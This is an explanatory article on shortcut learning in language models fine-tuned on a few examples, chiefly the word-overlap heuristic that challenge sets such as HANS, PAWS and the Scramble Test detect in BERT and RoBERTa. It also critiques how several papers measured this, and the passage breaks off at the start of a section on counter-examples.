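# Shortcuts and instability in language models fine-tuned on a few examples

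## Adapting a language model with a few examples, and how shortcuts are tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. Developers make one by pre-training, in which they run a huge quantity of general text through the network, hide some of the words, and adjust the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the hidden words better. GPT models predict the next word, while BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which appear in most of the experiments on this subject, predict words blanked out of the middle of a passage.

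Someone who wants a pre-trained language model to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable still has to adapt it, usually with labelled examples (inputs paired with the right answer). Labelling costs money because people have to do it, so there is a lot of interest in using few examples. Few-shot fine-tuning means updating a pre-trained model's weights on a small number of labelled examples, and by the usual measure it works surprisingly well. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) got RoBERTa-large to around 90% accuracy on most two-way sentence classification tasks with 32 training examples.

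Such a score is hard to interpret because the model may have learned either the task or a shortcut, a rule that predicts the label on data like the training data but is not the intended task. The outcome can also be unstable, with two training runs on identical examples producing different classifiers. This happens because each run depends on a random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers worked out most of this between 2018 and 2023, on models that are tiny by current standards. The standard BERT has a little over 100 million parameters (weights), while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

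### Two tasks built from pairs of sentences

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". For example, if the premise is "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis is "The scientist resigned", the right label is neutral, because the scientist may or may not have resigned too. A hasty reader could still answer "entailment", because the premise ends with the exact words of the hypothesis.

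Two large English datasets dominate the research. For SNLI, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote sentences that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. MNLI covers several genres of text. *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) lists 549,367 training pairs in SNLI and 391,176 in MNLI.

Paraphrase identification is a closely related task with only two labels, which indicate whether or not two texts mean the same thing. Its standard dataset is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled by whether one duplicates the other.

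### Four ways to adapt a model

The cheapest option is zero-shot use, with no labelled examples at all. The trick is to phrase the task as something the model can already do, which for BERT and RoBERTa is filling a gap. A template turns the pair above into "The managers near the scientist resigned? ____, the scientist resigned." Three label words stand for the three labels: "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction. The network gives every word in its vocabulary a score *s* for the gap, and the scores of the label words become probabilities:

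$$p(\text{neutral}) = \frac{e^{s(\text{Maybe})}}{e^{s(\text{Yes})} + e^{s(\text{Maybe})} + e^{s(\text{No})}}$$

The model's answer is the label word with the highest probability. Liu (2021) named the general approach "prompt-based learning" in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a survey of such methods.

In-context learning gives the model examples without changing its weights. The user puts some solved pairs before the new one, each in the same template with its gap already filled ("A dog is running? Yes, an animal is running."). The model reads these pairs before filling the gap in the new one. GPT-3 made this method famous, with up to 32 examples in the prompt.

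Classifier-head fine-tuning doesn't use a template. The network turns the premise and hypothesis into a single list of numbers, the vector **h**, which has 1,024 entries in RoBERTa-large. A new output layer, the "head", multiplies **h** by a matrix **W** with one row per label, and the model predicts the label with the highest result. NLI has three labels, so the head adds 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 new weights. These start out random because pre-training only taught the network to produce words, which leaves no weights to copy for a label such as "entailment". Before training, any row of **W** could stand for any label, so the model's first answer about the managers and the scientist is arbitrary. Training then adjusts the new head and the old weights together, and the same few examples have to establish both which row stands for which label and how to tell the relations apart.

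Prompt-based fine-tuning uses the template again but also updates the model's weights. Training on the managers pair makes "Maybe" more probable in the gap. The method adds no parameters that would have to start from random values, because the model already has output weights for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", learned from the text in which those words occurred. Training starts from the zero-shot model.

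Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, gave a nice argument for why the wording should help. Suppose one text praises the best pizza somebody has ever had and carries label A, and another complains that better sushi costs half as much and carries label B. Which label goes to a text that calls a pizza average and not worth the price? The two examples can't settle it, because A and B might be about the food or about the money. Tell the learner that the task concerns prices, and the answer is plainly B. (The same argument explains why shortcuts are a worry in the first place. A small set of examples fits many rules.)

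Gao and colleagues compared all four methods on MNLI with RoBERTa-large. The fine-tuning figures in the first four rows use 16 examples per label.

| Method | Do the weights change? | New weights | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | no | none | 50.8% |
| In-context learning, 32 examples | no | none | 52.0% |
| Classifier-head fine-tuning | yes | 3,072 | 45.8% |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | yes | none | 68.3% |
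| Classifier-head fine-tuning, full training set | yes | 3,072 | 89.8% |

With so few examples, the classifier head did worse than the same model given no examples. Its results also varied most, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over five random draws of training data, compared with 2.3 for prompt-based fine-tuning. The weak in-context result probably reflects the model more than the method. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest that smaller models may lack abilities that GPT-3 had.

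More data narrows the gap between fine-tuning with a classifier head and fine-tuning with a template. On SNLI, classifier-head fine-tuning matched Gao and colleagues' full method, which also puts solved examples in the input, at around 256 examples per label. On MNLI, with 1,000 examples in total, Schick and Schütze still measured 73.1% for a classifier head against 85.3% for their own procedure. But that procedure also trains several models with different templates and uses many unlabelled pairs, so the difference can't be attributed to the template alone.

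### How few is "few"?

Papers on few-shot fine-tuning count their examples in different ways. A common measure is K, the number of examples per label, so K = 16 means 32 examples for a two-way task and 48 for three-way NLI. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, went up to K = 512. Chen and colleagues used percentages of the full training set, and the same percentage gives a very different number of examples for IMDB, which has about 20,000 film reviews, than for SNLI.

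| Study | "Few" as stated | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.05% of IMDB | about 10 reviews |
| Gao and colleagues | K = 16, NLI | 48 pairs |
| Schick and Schütze | 10 to 1,000 in total | 10 to 1,000 |
| Utama and colleagues | K = 512, NLI | 1,536 pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | 1% of SNLI | about 5,500 pairs |

The count in the bottom row is about 550 times the count in the top row. These counts can understate how much labelled data a method uses, because a researcher may use further labelled examples to choose settings such as the learning rate. Gao and colleagues used a second labelled set as large as the training set, which brought their total from 48 NLI pairs to 96. Schick and Schütze used no extra labelled examples and fixed the settings in advance.

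Utama and colleagues found that a model can rely more heavily on the word-overlap shortcut as the number of examples (K) grows, so a claim about "few-shot" models that is true at K = 16 may be false at K = 512.

### Why an ordinary test can miss a shortcut

Researchers normally collect one large set of examples, train a model on most of it and test it on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out examples is called in-distribution accuracy. It can be high even when the model relies on a shortcut, because the training and test examples share the same regularities, so a shortcut that works in training also works on the test.

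Word overlap is a regularity of this kind. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, ranked the pairs in SNLI by the share of words that the two sentences have in common. Contradictions make up a third of the dataset but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most overlap, and about half of those 1,000 are entailments. The pattern is similar in QQP, a dataset of question pairs from Quora. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found roughly 1,000 pairs in QQP made up of exactly the same words, and only 20% of them differ in meaning. A model that treats shared words as shared meaning will be right about most such pairs, and training does little to correct it because the exceptions are too rare to add much to the loss.

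To build a challenge set, researchers pick a shortcut they suspect and write or generate examples on which it gives the wrong answer, usually alongside others on which it gives the right one. A model that relies on the shortcut then fails on the first group. However, a challenge set only tests for the shortcut the researchers had in mind.

### HANS

The best-known challenge set for NLI is HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it around three shortcuts, each of which leads to the answer "entailment":

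- Lexical overlap: every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This goes wrong when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The managers and the scientist are a HANS example of how this fails.
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept", but doesn't imply it.

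These categories are nested, because every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence has complete lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues kept the groups separate by making sure that no lexical overlap pair was also a subsequence pair, and no subsequence pair was also a constituent pair.

A program generated the sentence pairs from 30 templates, ten for each of the three shortcuts. Each shortcut gives the right answer on five of its templates and the wrong answer on the other five. Each template yields 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The running example comes from a template that is roughly "the *noun* near the *noun* *verb*", with other prepositions sometimes replacing "near".

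McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out other causes of error. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, such as one in which a book reads a student. For templates that depend on the grammar of a particular verb, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each of the constructions involved. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. When the right answer is non-entailment, a model with three labels gets credit for either "neutral" or "contradiction".

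A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, because it gets every pair in the entailment half right and every pair in the non-entailment half wrong. A model that guesses at random among its three labels also averages 50%, because it gets a third of the entailment pairs and two thirds of the non-entailment pairs right. Both models get about the same overall score, so accuracy on the non-entailment half is more informative.

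BERT shows why. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it on the whole of MNLI, so a shortage of data was no excuse, and it scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS it went like this:

| Shortcut | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The six figures show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. Their average, about 55%, would suggest only that it was slightly better than guessing. BERT was right on 6% of the pairs from the same template as the managers and the scientist, and on none of the pairs that simply swapped subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators").

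The HANS sentences are somewhat hard even for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample, and linguists who hadn't seen the dataset before averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes. BERT also seems to have the grammar it needs, since in separate work by Yoav Goldberg it did well on subject–verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame mainly the training data, which contains few pairs that contradict the shortcuts.

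The result has held up for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts automatically, reports results for a standard BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. The model scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap. The margin on the last score is plus or minus 9.8 points, slightly larger than the score.

### PAWS and the Scramble Test

PAWS tests paraphrase models much as HANS tests NLI models, but it builds its examples from sentences that people wrote. Zhang and colleagues took sentences from Quora and Wikipedia, used a program to swap words of the same kind within each sentence, and kept only the results that a language model rated as natural. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" is paired with "Can a good person become bad?", which has the same words but a different meaning. Because swapping mostly produces non-paraphrases, they balanced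 the Wikipedia part by translating sentences into German and back, which tends to reorder the words but keep the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

The Quora part of PAWS remained unbalanced, with paraphrases making up only 31.3% of its pairs, so the 50% baseline from HANS doesn't apply. A model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 31.3%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores 68.7%. After training on QQP, BERT scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS, very close to the score for always answering "paraphrase".

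The Scramble Test is older and simpler. Dasgupta and colleagues generated comparisons from a few fixed patterns. The premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman", although the two contain the same words, and it entails an exact copy of itself. Half the pairs are contradictions and half are entailments, so a model that ignores word order can't score above 50%. Other patterns use "less" or "not", but Utama and colleagues used only this word-order set. Dasgupta and colleagues tested InferSent, a system from before BERT that turns each sentence into a vector. It scored 84.8% on SNLI and 50.4% on the word-order set, where it labelled most pairs as entailment. Only the contradiction pairs are informative, because the entailment pairs are identical sentences and therefore trivially easy.

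People who build NLI datasets now often check for such shortcuts before release. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that guesses the label from word overlap alone. The rule reached a weighted F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 57.0% on the raw data and 39.7% on the filtered "hard" set. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether the labels in a new Hebrew dataset can be guessed from the hypothesis without the premise. Two simple classifiers scored 40.7% and 42.4%, where chance is 33.3%, so the hypotheses still contain some clues. The paper also tests two of the smaller commercial models of 2026 zero-shot. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had an F1 score of 0.79 out of 1 and GPT-5.4 mini had 0.73, while two human annotators scored 0.82 and 0.89.

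## How fine-tuning on a few examples brings in the word-overlap shortcut

Prompt-based fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model, so researchers can test for the word-overlap shortcut before and after training. Utama and colleagues did this in 2021 with RoBERTa-large.

They paired three training sets with three challenge sets: MNLI with HANS, QQP with PAWS, and SNLI with the word-order part of the Scramble Test. For each training set they drew samples of 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 examples per label, five at each size. They kept the learning rate and batch size the same throughout. These are their scores for the model before any fine-tuning and their median scores at the largest sample size:

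| Test | Before fine-tuning | After 512 examples per label |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 51.1 | 84.3 |
| HANS (accuracy) | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| QQP (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 |
| PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 49.7 | 88.1 |
| Scramble Test (accuracy) | 64.7 | 50.1 |

All three ordinary scores rose by more than 30 points, while the challenge scores all fell. On the challenge sets, the fine-tuned model scored close to a model that always treats shared words as shared meaning. Such a model would score 50% on HANS and the Scramble Test, and its F1 on the Quora part of PAWS would be about 24 if that score averages the F1s for duplicates and non-duplicates.

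On the lexical overlap pairs in HANS, accuracy reached 100% where the right answer is "entailment" and dropped below 10% where it is not. So the fine-tuned model nearly always predicted "entailment", even for pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

Utama and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the training samples, which contain few or no counter-examples to it. If nearly all the pairs with heavy overlap are entailments, the model can reduce its loss by making "Yes" more probable whenever the sentences share many words. A bigger sample has the same proportion of counter-examples on average but makes this pattern clearer, which is probably why the shortcut gets stronger as the sample grows.

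To include more counter-examples, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI samples in which each label had equal numbers of pairs with complete word overlap, at least half, less than half, and none. This helped in some cases. With 64 examples per label, accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS was 35.1%, compared with 1.1% for ordinary samples. But with 512 it was only 15.8% (±16.5 points), even though about a quarter of the neutral and contradiction pairs had complete overlap. With 16, the balanced samples did worse than the ordinary ones (9.3% against 34.4%). A lack of counter-examples therefore seems to be only part of the reason models learn the shortcut.

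### Other templates, smaller models and the classifier head

Utama and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the MNLI experiment with three more templates, which Gao and colleagues had generated automatically. These templates have unusual label words, such as "Fine" for entailment, "Plus" for neutral and "Otherwise" for contradiction. Across the four templates, HANS accuracy fell from between 61.3% and 62.6% before fine-tuning to between 52.7% and 56.0% after fine-tuning on 512 examples per label. MNLI accuracy after fine-tuning was about 84% with each template.

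They also ran three smaller models. Each cell below gives the score before fine-tuning and then the score after 512 examples per label.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS (F1) | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1 → 84.3 | 62.6 → 54.8 | 51.8 → 29.6 | 64.7 → 50.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 → 74.4 | 58.1 → 49.9 | 41.5 → 26.9 | 56.4 → 48.5 |
| BERT-large | 45.3 → 70.9 | 55.4 → 50.0 | 33.4 → 26.3 | 54.8 → 49.5 |
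| BERT-base | 43.5 → 63.2 | 55.9 → 50.1 | 50.8 → 29.1 | 49.9 → 42.6 |

All twelve challenge scores fell, although the smaller models' scores often had little room to fall. BERT-base, for example, was already at chance on the Scramble Test. Rajaee and colleagues got very similar results for BERT in their own experiment, with 61.4% on MNLI and 50.0% on HANS after 512 examples per label.

Fine-tuning with a classifier head also brings in the word-overlap shortcut. At 512 examples per label, it scored slightly below prompt-based fine-tuning on all six tests, with 52.6% on HANS and 49.8% on the Scramble Test. With fewer examples, the model's answers on HANS were close to random and varied a lot from sample to sample. Once the model began to learn MNLI, it labelled nearly every high-overlap pair as entailment. The template therefore isn't the source of the shortcut, though it offers little protection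 against it.

### Does longer training make it worse?

A larger sample also means more updates to the weights if the number of epochs (passes through the sample) stays the same. With 512 examples per label, an MNLI sample has 1,536 pairs, so an epoch takes 192 updates at eight pairs per update. With 32 examples per label, an epoch takes 12. The extra updates, rather than the extra examples, could be bringing in the shortcut.

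To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the number of training steps, Utama and colleagues trained on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 epochs and on 512 per label for one to nine. In both cases, accuracy on the non-entailment pairs dropped almost immediately and then stayed about level. After the same number of steps, the model trained on fewer examples did better on HANS. They concluded that the number of examples matters more.

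This seems to conflict with a remark by Min, Yang and Wein (2025) in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI's large training set for three epochs and got 52% on HANS, but noted that training for more than ten epochs improves the HANS score significantly. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, also found that models need longer fine-tuning to do well on HANS. To explain this, they cite Lifu Tu and colleagues, who found that MNLI contains a few pairs like the difficult ones in HANS, that models take longer to learn these pairs, and that longer training didn't help without them.

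If that is right, the results are compatible. Ten epochs on MNLI amount to millions of presentations, and the rare counter-examples keep recurring after the model has learned the easy pairs. Nine epochs on a sample of 1,536 pairs amount to fewer than 14,000 presentations, perhaps with hardly any counter-examples among them. So the finding that extra steps don't matter applies to small samples and shouldn't be extended to fine-tuning in general.

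It's less clear how much training for longer helps, even with the full dataset. When Rajaee and colleagues trained on all of MNLI for 20 epochs instead of three, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose only from 29.3% to 32.6%, which is within the variation between runs. RoBERTa-base stayed at 48.2%.

Fine-tuning on more examples doesn't always strengthen the shortcut. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all of MNLI, which has several hundred thousand examples, and got about 80% on HANS. Together with Utama and colleagues' results, this suggests that the model's HANS score starts at 62.6%, falls to 54.8% with 1,536 examples, and later rises well above where it started. The two groups used different training procedures, which can affect scores a great deal. BERT-base scored 54% with one of Bhargava and colleagues' training programs and 69% with the other. But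 the 25-point gap in RoBERTa-large is hard to explain by training procedure alone.

### How robust was the model to begin with?

Utama and colleagues describe the model as more robust to the shortcut before fine-tuning, and say that fine-tuning can be "destructive" to this robustness. That would be an important finding, because it would mean the model lost useful knowledge. But their argument depends on how good the original model was.

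Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scored higher on HANS and the Scramble Test than on the ordinary tests. This comparison is misleading because guessing gives 50% on HANS but only 33.3% on MNLI. The model was 12.6 points above guessing on HANS and 17.8 points above it on MNLI.

Results on HANS also depend on how the answers are scored. Utama and colleagues add the model's probabilities for "Maybe" and "No" to get the probability of non-entailment. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.45, "Maybe" 0.30 and "No" 0.25. On MNLI the answer would be entailment, because "Yes" is the most probable word. On HANS it would be non-entailment, because "Maybe" and "No" add up to 0.55.

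An answer counts as "entailment" only if "Yes" gets more than half of the total probability. A model that gives each word a third of the probability would therefore answer "non-entailment" every time and score 100% on the half of HANS that is meant to be difficult. Fine-tuning usually makes a model more confident, so part of the drop in accuracy on that half could come from "Yes" passing 0.5 more often.

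A bias toward one answer can't explain the whole score. A model that gives the same answer to everything gets 50% overall, and this one got 62.6%, so it must have distinguished some of the pairs. But an overall score of about 62.5% could come from 63% on one half and 62% on the other, or from 90% on non-entailment and 35% on entailment, and only the first would look robust. Utama and colleagues plot the halves separately, and accuracy on the entailment pairs rises with training. So the original model was also rejecting some hypotheses that follow from the premise.

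Rajaee and colleagues give exact figures for both halves, though for BERT rather than RoBERTa-large:

| Examples per label | MNLI | HANS, entailment pairs | HANS, non-entailment pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% |

Before fine-tuning, BERT did not lean strongly toward either answer. It answered "entailment" for 57.5% of the pairs where that is right and for 46.9% of the pairs where it is wrong. This supports Rajaee and colleagues' conclusion that the overlap shortcut comes from fine-tuning and not from pre-training. I think BERT lacked the shortcut at this stage but also had little ability to do the task without it.

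The Scramble Test raises similar doubts about RoBERTa-large, which scored 64.7% overall. Half of the test's pairs are two copies of the same sentence. If the model labelled all of these as entailments, it got only 29.4% of the contradictions right. If it did better on the contradictions, it must have mislabelled some of the copies, and a model that sometimes fails to recognise that a sentence entails itself isn't robust in any useful sense.

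Another problem with "destructive" is that accuracy alone can't show whether fine-tuning erased the model's knowledge or just moved its answers past a cut-off. For example, the probability of "Yes" might typically be 0.6 for entailment pairs and 0.4 for the others before fine-tuning, and 0.95 and 0.85 afterwards. The model still ranks the pairs correctly, so it hasn't lost the information. But both probabilities are now above 0.5, so accuracy on the non-entailment half falls from 100% to zero. Utama and colleagues brought accuracy on HANS back up to 60.2% by penalising changes to the pre-trained weights, but we would expect that under either explanation.

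Their experiments do show that few-shot fine-tuning made the model treat word overlap as entailment far more consistently than before. The weak starting point is specific to these models, since Min and colleagues got 82% on HANS from GPT-4o with no examples.

### Forty-eight examples can be enough

Few-shot fine-tuning might be safer than ordinary fine-tuning, because a model that sees only a few examples has less opportunity to pick up a dataset's quirks. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) tested this idea in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with the usual "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" template on 16 examples per label, or 48 pairs in total, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

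After training on MNLI, the model averaged 98.7% on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer and 7.4% on those where it gives the wrong one, or about 53% overall. BERT showed much the same pattern after McCoy and colleagues trained it on all of MNLI. The 53% is also close to the 54.8% that Utama and colleagues found with 32 times as many examples. So a model can learn the shortcut almost fully even from the smallest training set in either study.

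With so few examples, it probably matters a lot which ones are chosen. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiment with 16 examples per label, BERT's accuracy on the entailment half of HANS had a standard deviation of 16.5 points. The training dataset matters too. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on SNLI instead of MNLI, accuracy on the difficult half averaged 31.7%.

They also tested whether the model used word order by giving the same fine-tuned model HANS sentences with their words shuffled. For example, "The president was advised by the doctor" might become "The doctor by the president advised was". The shuffled sentences no longer mean anything, but they kept their old labels. If the model depends on grammar, shuffling should change its answers a lot.

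| Fine-tuned on | Type of overlap | Entailment pairs: original / shuffled | Non-entailment pairs: original / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical overlap | 99.0% / 92.3% | 9.3% / 6.8% |
| MNLI | Subsequence | 99.6% / 89.5% | 3.9% / 7.6% |
| MNLI | Constituent | 97.4% / 89.9% | 8.9% / 12.4% |
| SNLI | Lexical overlap | 87.8% / 80.7% | 57.0% / 16.7% |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 90.9% / 85.2% | 20.6% / 18.6% |
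| SNLI | Constituent | 95.3% / 75.8% | 17.6% / 25.8% |

The model fine-tuned on MNLI hardly reacted when the words were out of order. It still answered "entailment" about nine times in ten, whichever half the pair came from, as one would expect if it mostly relied on which words the sentences share. Kavumba and colleagues say the same of the SNLI model, but its accuracy on the non-entailment lexical overlap pairs fell from 57.0% to 16.7% when the words were out of order, so it must have been using word order to some extent. Its accuracy with the words in order varied by 17.8 points between seeds, so some of the three runs may have learned much more than others.

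All these HANS results come from sentence pairs with extremely high word overlap. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) notes that training sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with only one or two in common, whereas HANS sentences are shorter and share all but one or two. Rajaee and colleagues studied the whole range of overlap. They trained BERT on all of MNLI and sorted the pairs in SNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. BERT got only 13.3% of the non-entailment pairs right when all the hypothesis words occurred in the premise, compared with 83.0% when at least 80% but not all of them did.

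BERT was biased towards non-entailment when the premise and hypothesis shared few words. Where fewer than a fifth of the hypothesis words occurred in the premise, it recognised 96.7% of the non-entailments but only 55.5% of the entailments. HANS can't detect this bias because it has no such pairs. These figures come from training on the full dataset, so they don't show at what levels of overlap each bias would appear after training on 48 examples. But they suggest that a model can do terribly on HANS and still give reasonable answers on pairs whose overlap is high but incomplete.

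### Cues in a common-sense task

Word overlap is only one shortcut. Kavumba and colleagues divide shortcuts into context cues, which a model can use only if it sees both parts of the input, and contextless cues, which indicate the answer on their own. Word overlap is a context cue because it depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. The word "not" would be a contextless cue if it appeared mostly in correct answers.

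They studied both kinds using COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test of common-sense reasoning. Each question gives a premise, such as "I tipped the bottle", and asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect. Here the choices are that the liquid in the bottle froze or that it poured out. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

To find context cues, they shuffled the words within each answer choice and trained RoBERTa on the result. It still averaged 78%. They put the test questions that most of these models answered correctly in a "with cues" group and the rest in a "without cues" group. For contextless cues they used an existing split, based on what RoBERTa could answer after training on the answer choices alone. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 8 to 100 normal COPA questions and compared its accuracy on the groups:

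| Training examples | Context cues: with / without | Contextless cues: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0% / 55.7% | 79.1% / 77.4% |
| 16 | 81.6% / 57.9% | 77.0% / 77.4% |
| 32 | 82.4% / 53.5% | 77.7% / 76.8% |
| 64 | 84.4% / 53.8% | 80.2% / 78.1% |
| 96 | 87.0% / 57.9% | 83.7% / 80.4% |
| 100 | 87.9% / 54.2% | 84.6% / 80.0% |

With contextless cues, there was almost no gap up to 32 examples and only a 4.6-point gap at 100, so a small training set may offer some protection against this kind of cue. With context cues, the gap was at least 23 points at every training set size, and the model did little better than guessing on the "without cues" questions.

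I'm not convinced that the second gap is due to shortcuts, though. Shuffling the words in an answer doesn't remove all its meaning. Someone who reads "poured the bottle out in liquid the" can still use common sense to work out that it goes with tipping a bottle. Some of the questions in the "with cues" group may be ones whose answers depend more on the choice of words than on their order.

### Two problems with the "without cues" groups

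A more general problem is that Kavumba and colleagues put questions in the "without cues" group when models that had to rely on cues got them wrong. Some of these questions may have no cue, but others may have a cue that points to the wrong answer, or may be difficult or mislabelled. A model with no cue to go on will still get about half of the two-choice questions right by luck, so some questions without a cue will end up in the "with cues" group.

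A model that ignored cues could therefore still do worse on the "without cues" group, because its questions are harder. The "hard" part of MNLI's test sets has the same weakness, since according to *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) it consists of examples that a simple model couldn't get right from the hypothesis alone. Selecting examples this way doesn't always produce a gap, as the contextless COPA results show. But when there is a gap, we can't tell from its size how much of it comes from cues. HANS avoids the problem because its designers used rules to choose the cases where the shortcut gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one, without looking at any model's errors.

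The other problem affects the MNLI results. Kavumba and colleagues looked for contextless cues in NLI by training RoBERTa on the hypotheses without their premises, and report that it reached 90.1% on MNLI. They concluded that MNLI contains far more cues than anyone had realised. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues had reached 53.9% with a much simpler classifier.

Kavumba and colleagues' hypothesis-only figure of 90.1% for MNLI seems too high. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports 55.5%, and although a stronger model should find more cues, it should hardly find this many more. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the best comparison because it also used RoBERTa, reports 60.2%. The 90.1% is almost exactly what RoBERTa-large gets when it sees both sentences, which is 90.2% in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language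 Modeling* (2020). On SNLI, Kavumba and colleagues' hypothesis-only figure of 71.9% is close to the 71.4% in *Adversarial NLI*.

The most likely explanation is a mistake in the MNLI run that left the premises in the input. If so, the "without cues" group for MNLI consists of the roughly one pair in ten that a fully trained RoBERTa gets wrong even when given both sentences. The few-shot model scored 69.5% on the "with cues" group and 38.6% on the "without cues" group, but a gap like that is expected if the second group is simply very hard, so it would not be evidence about cues in the hypothesis. The SNLI gap (82.2% against 67.1%) doesn't have this problem, although the doubts about selection still apply. The HANS results don't depend on the hypothesis-only model, so they are the strongest evidence in the paper.

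### The same problem in a newer model

Newer models can also go wrong when their fine-tuning data doesn't settle which rule to use. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some training cases included an early suggestion that the model could use to guess the diagnosis, and the suggestion was right 70% of the time. On new cases the fine-tuned model scored 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a misleading one. This comparison doesn't separate what the model learned in fine-tuning from any earlier tendency to follow suggestions.

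Gao, Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is cleaner because two rules fit every example perfectly. Each of its 200 examples gives two numbers and an answer that is both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. For instance, 8 and 12 give 10. They then tested the model on pairs where the rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, for which the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

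## How many counter-examples it takes to rule out a shortcut

The arithmetic examples that Llama 3.1 saw fitted two rules equally well. Every training set has this problem to some degree, because any finite set of examples is consistent with many rules. This is underdetermination, and the usual loss does nothing to fix it. For *n* training examples, that loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

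where *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gives to the right label for example *i*. Only the training examples count. If the intended rule and a shortcut give the same label on all of them, a model can reach the same low loss by following either one. The outcome then depends on the model's inductive bias, its prior preference for some rules over others. The bias comes from the network's design, its pre-trained weights and the way training changes them.

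A single counter-example favours the intended rule over the shortcut, but only weakly. Suppose a model always gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is about 0.01 on an ordinary pair and at least 4.6 on a counter-example. With one counter-example among 1,536 pairs, the average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.013. The model can remove this small increase without giving up the shortcut, by memorising the pair or learning a narrow exception.

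A model can often fit real counter-examples by learning an exception to the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 261 pairs in MNLI's training data that contradict the lexical overlap shortcut, and 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"). A model can learn to predict contradiction when the hypothesis drops a "not", and still ignore word order in all other pairs.

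### The expected number in a small sample

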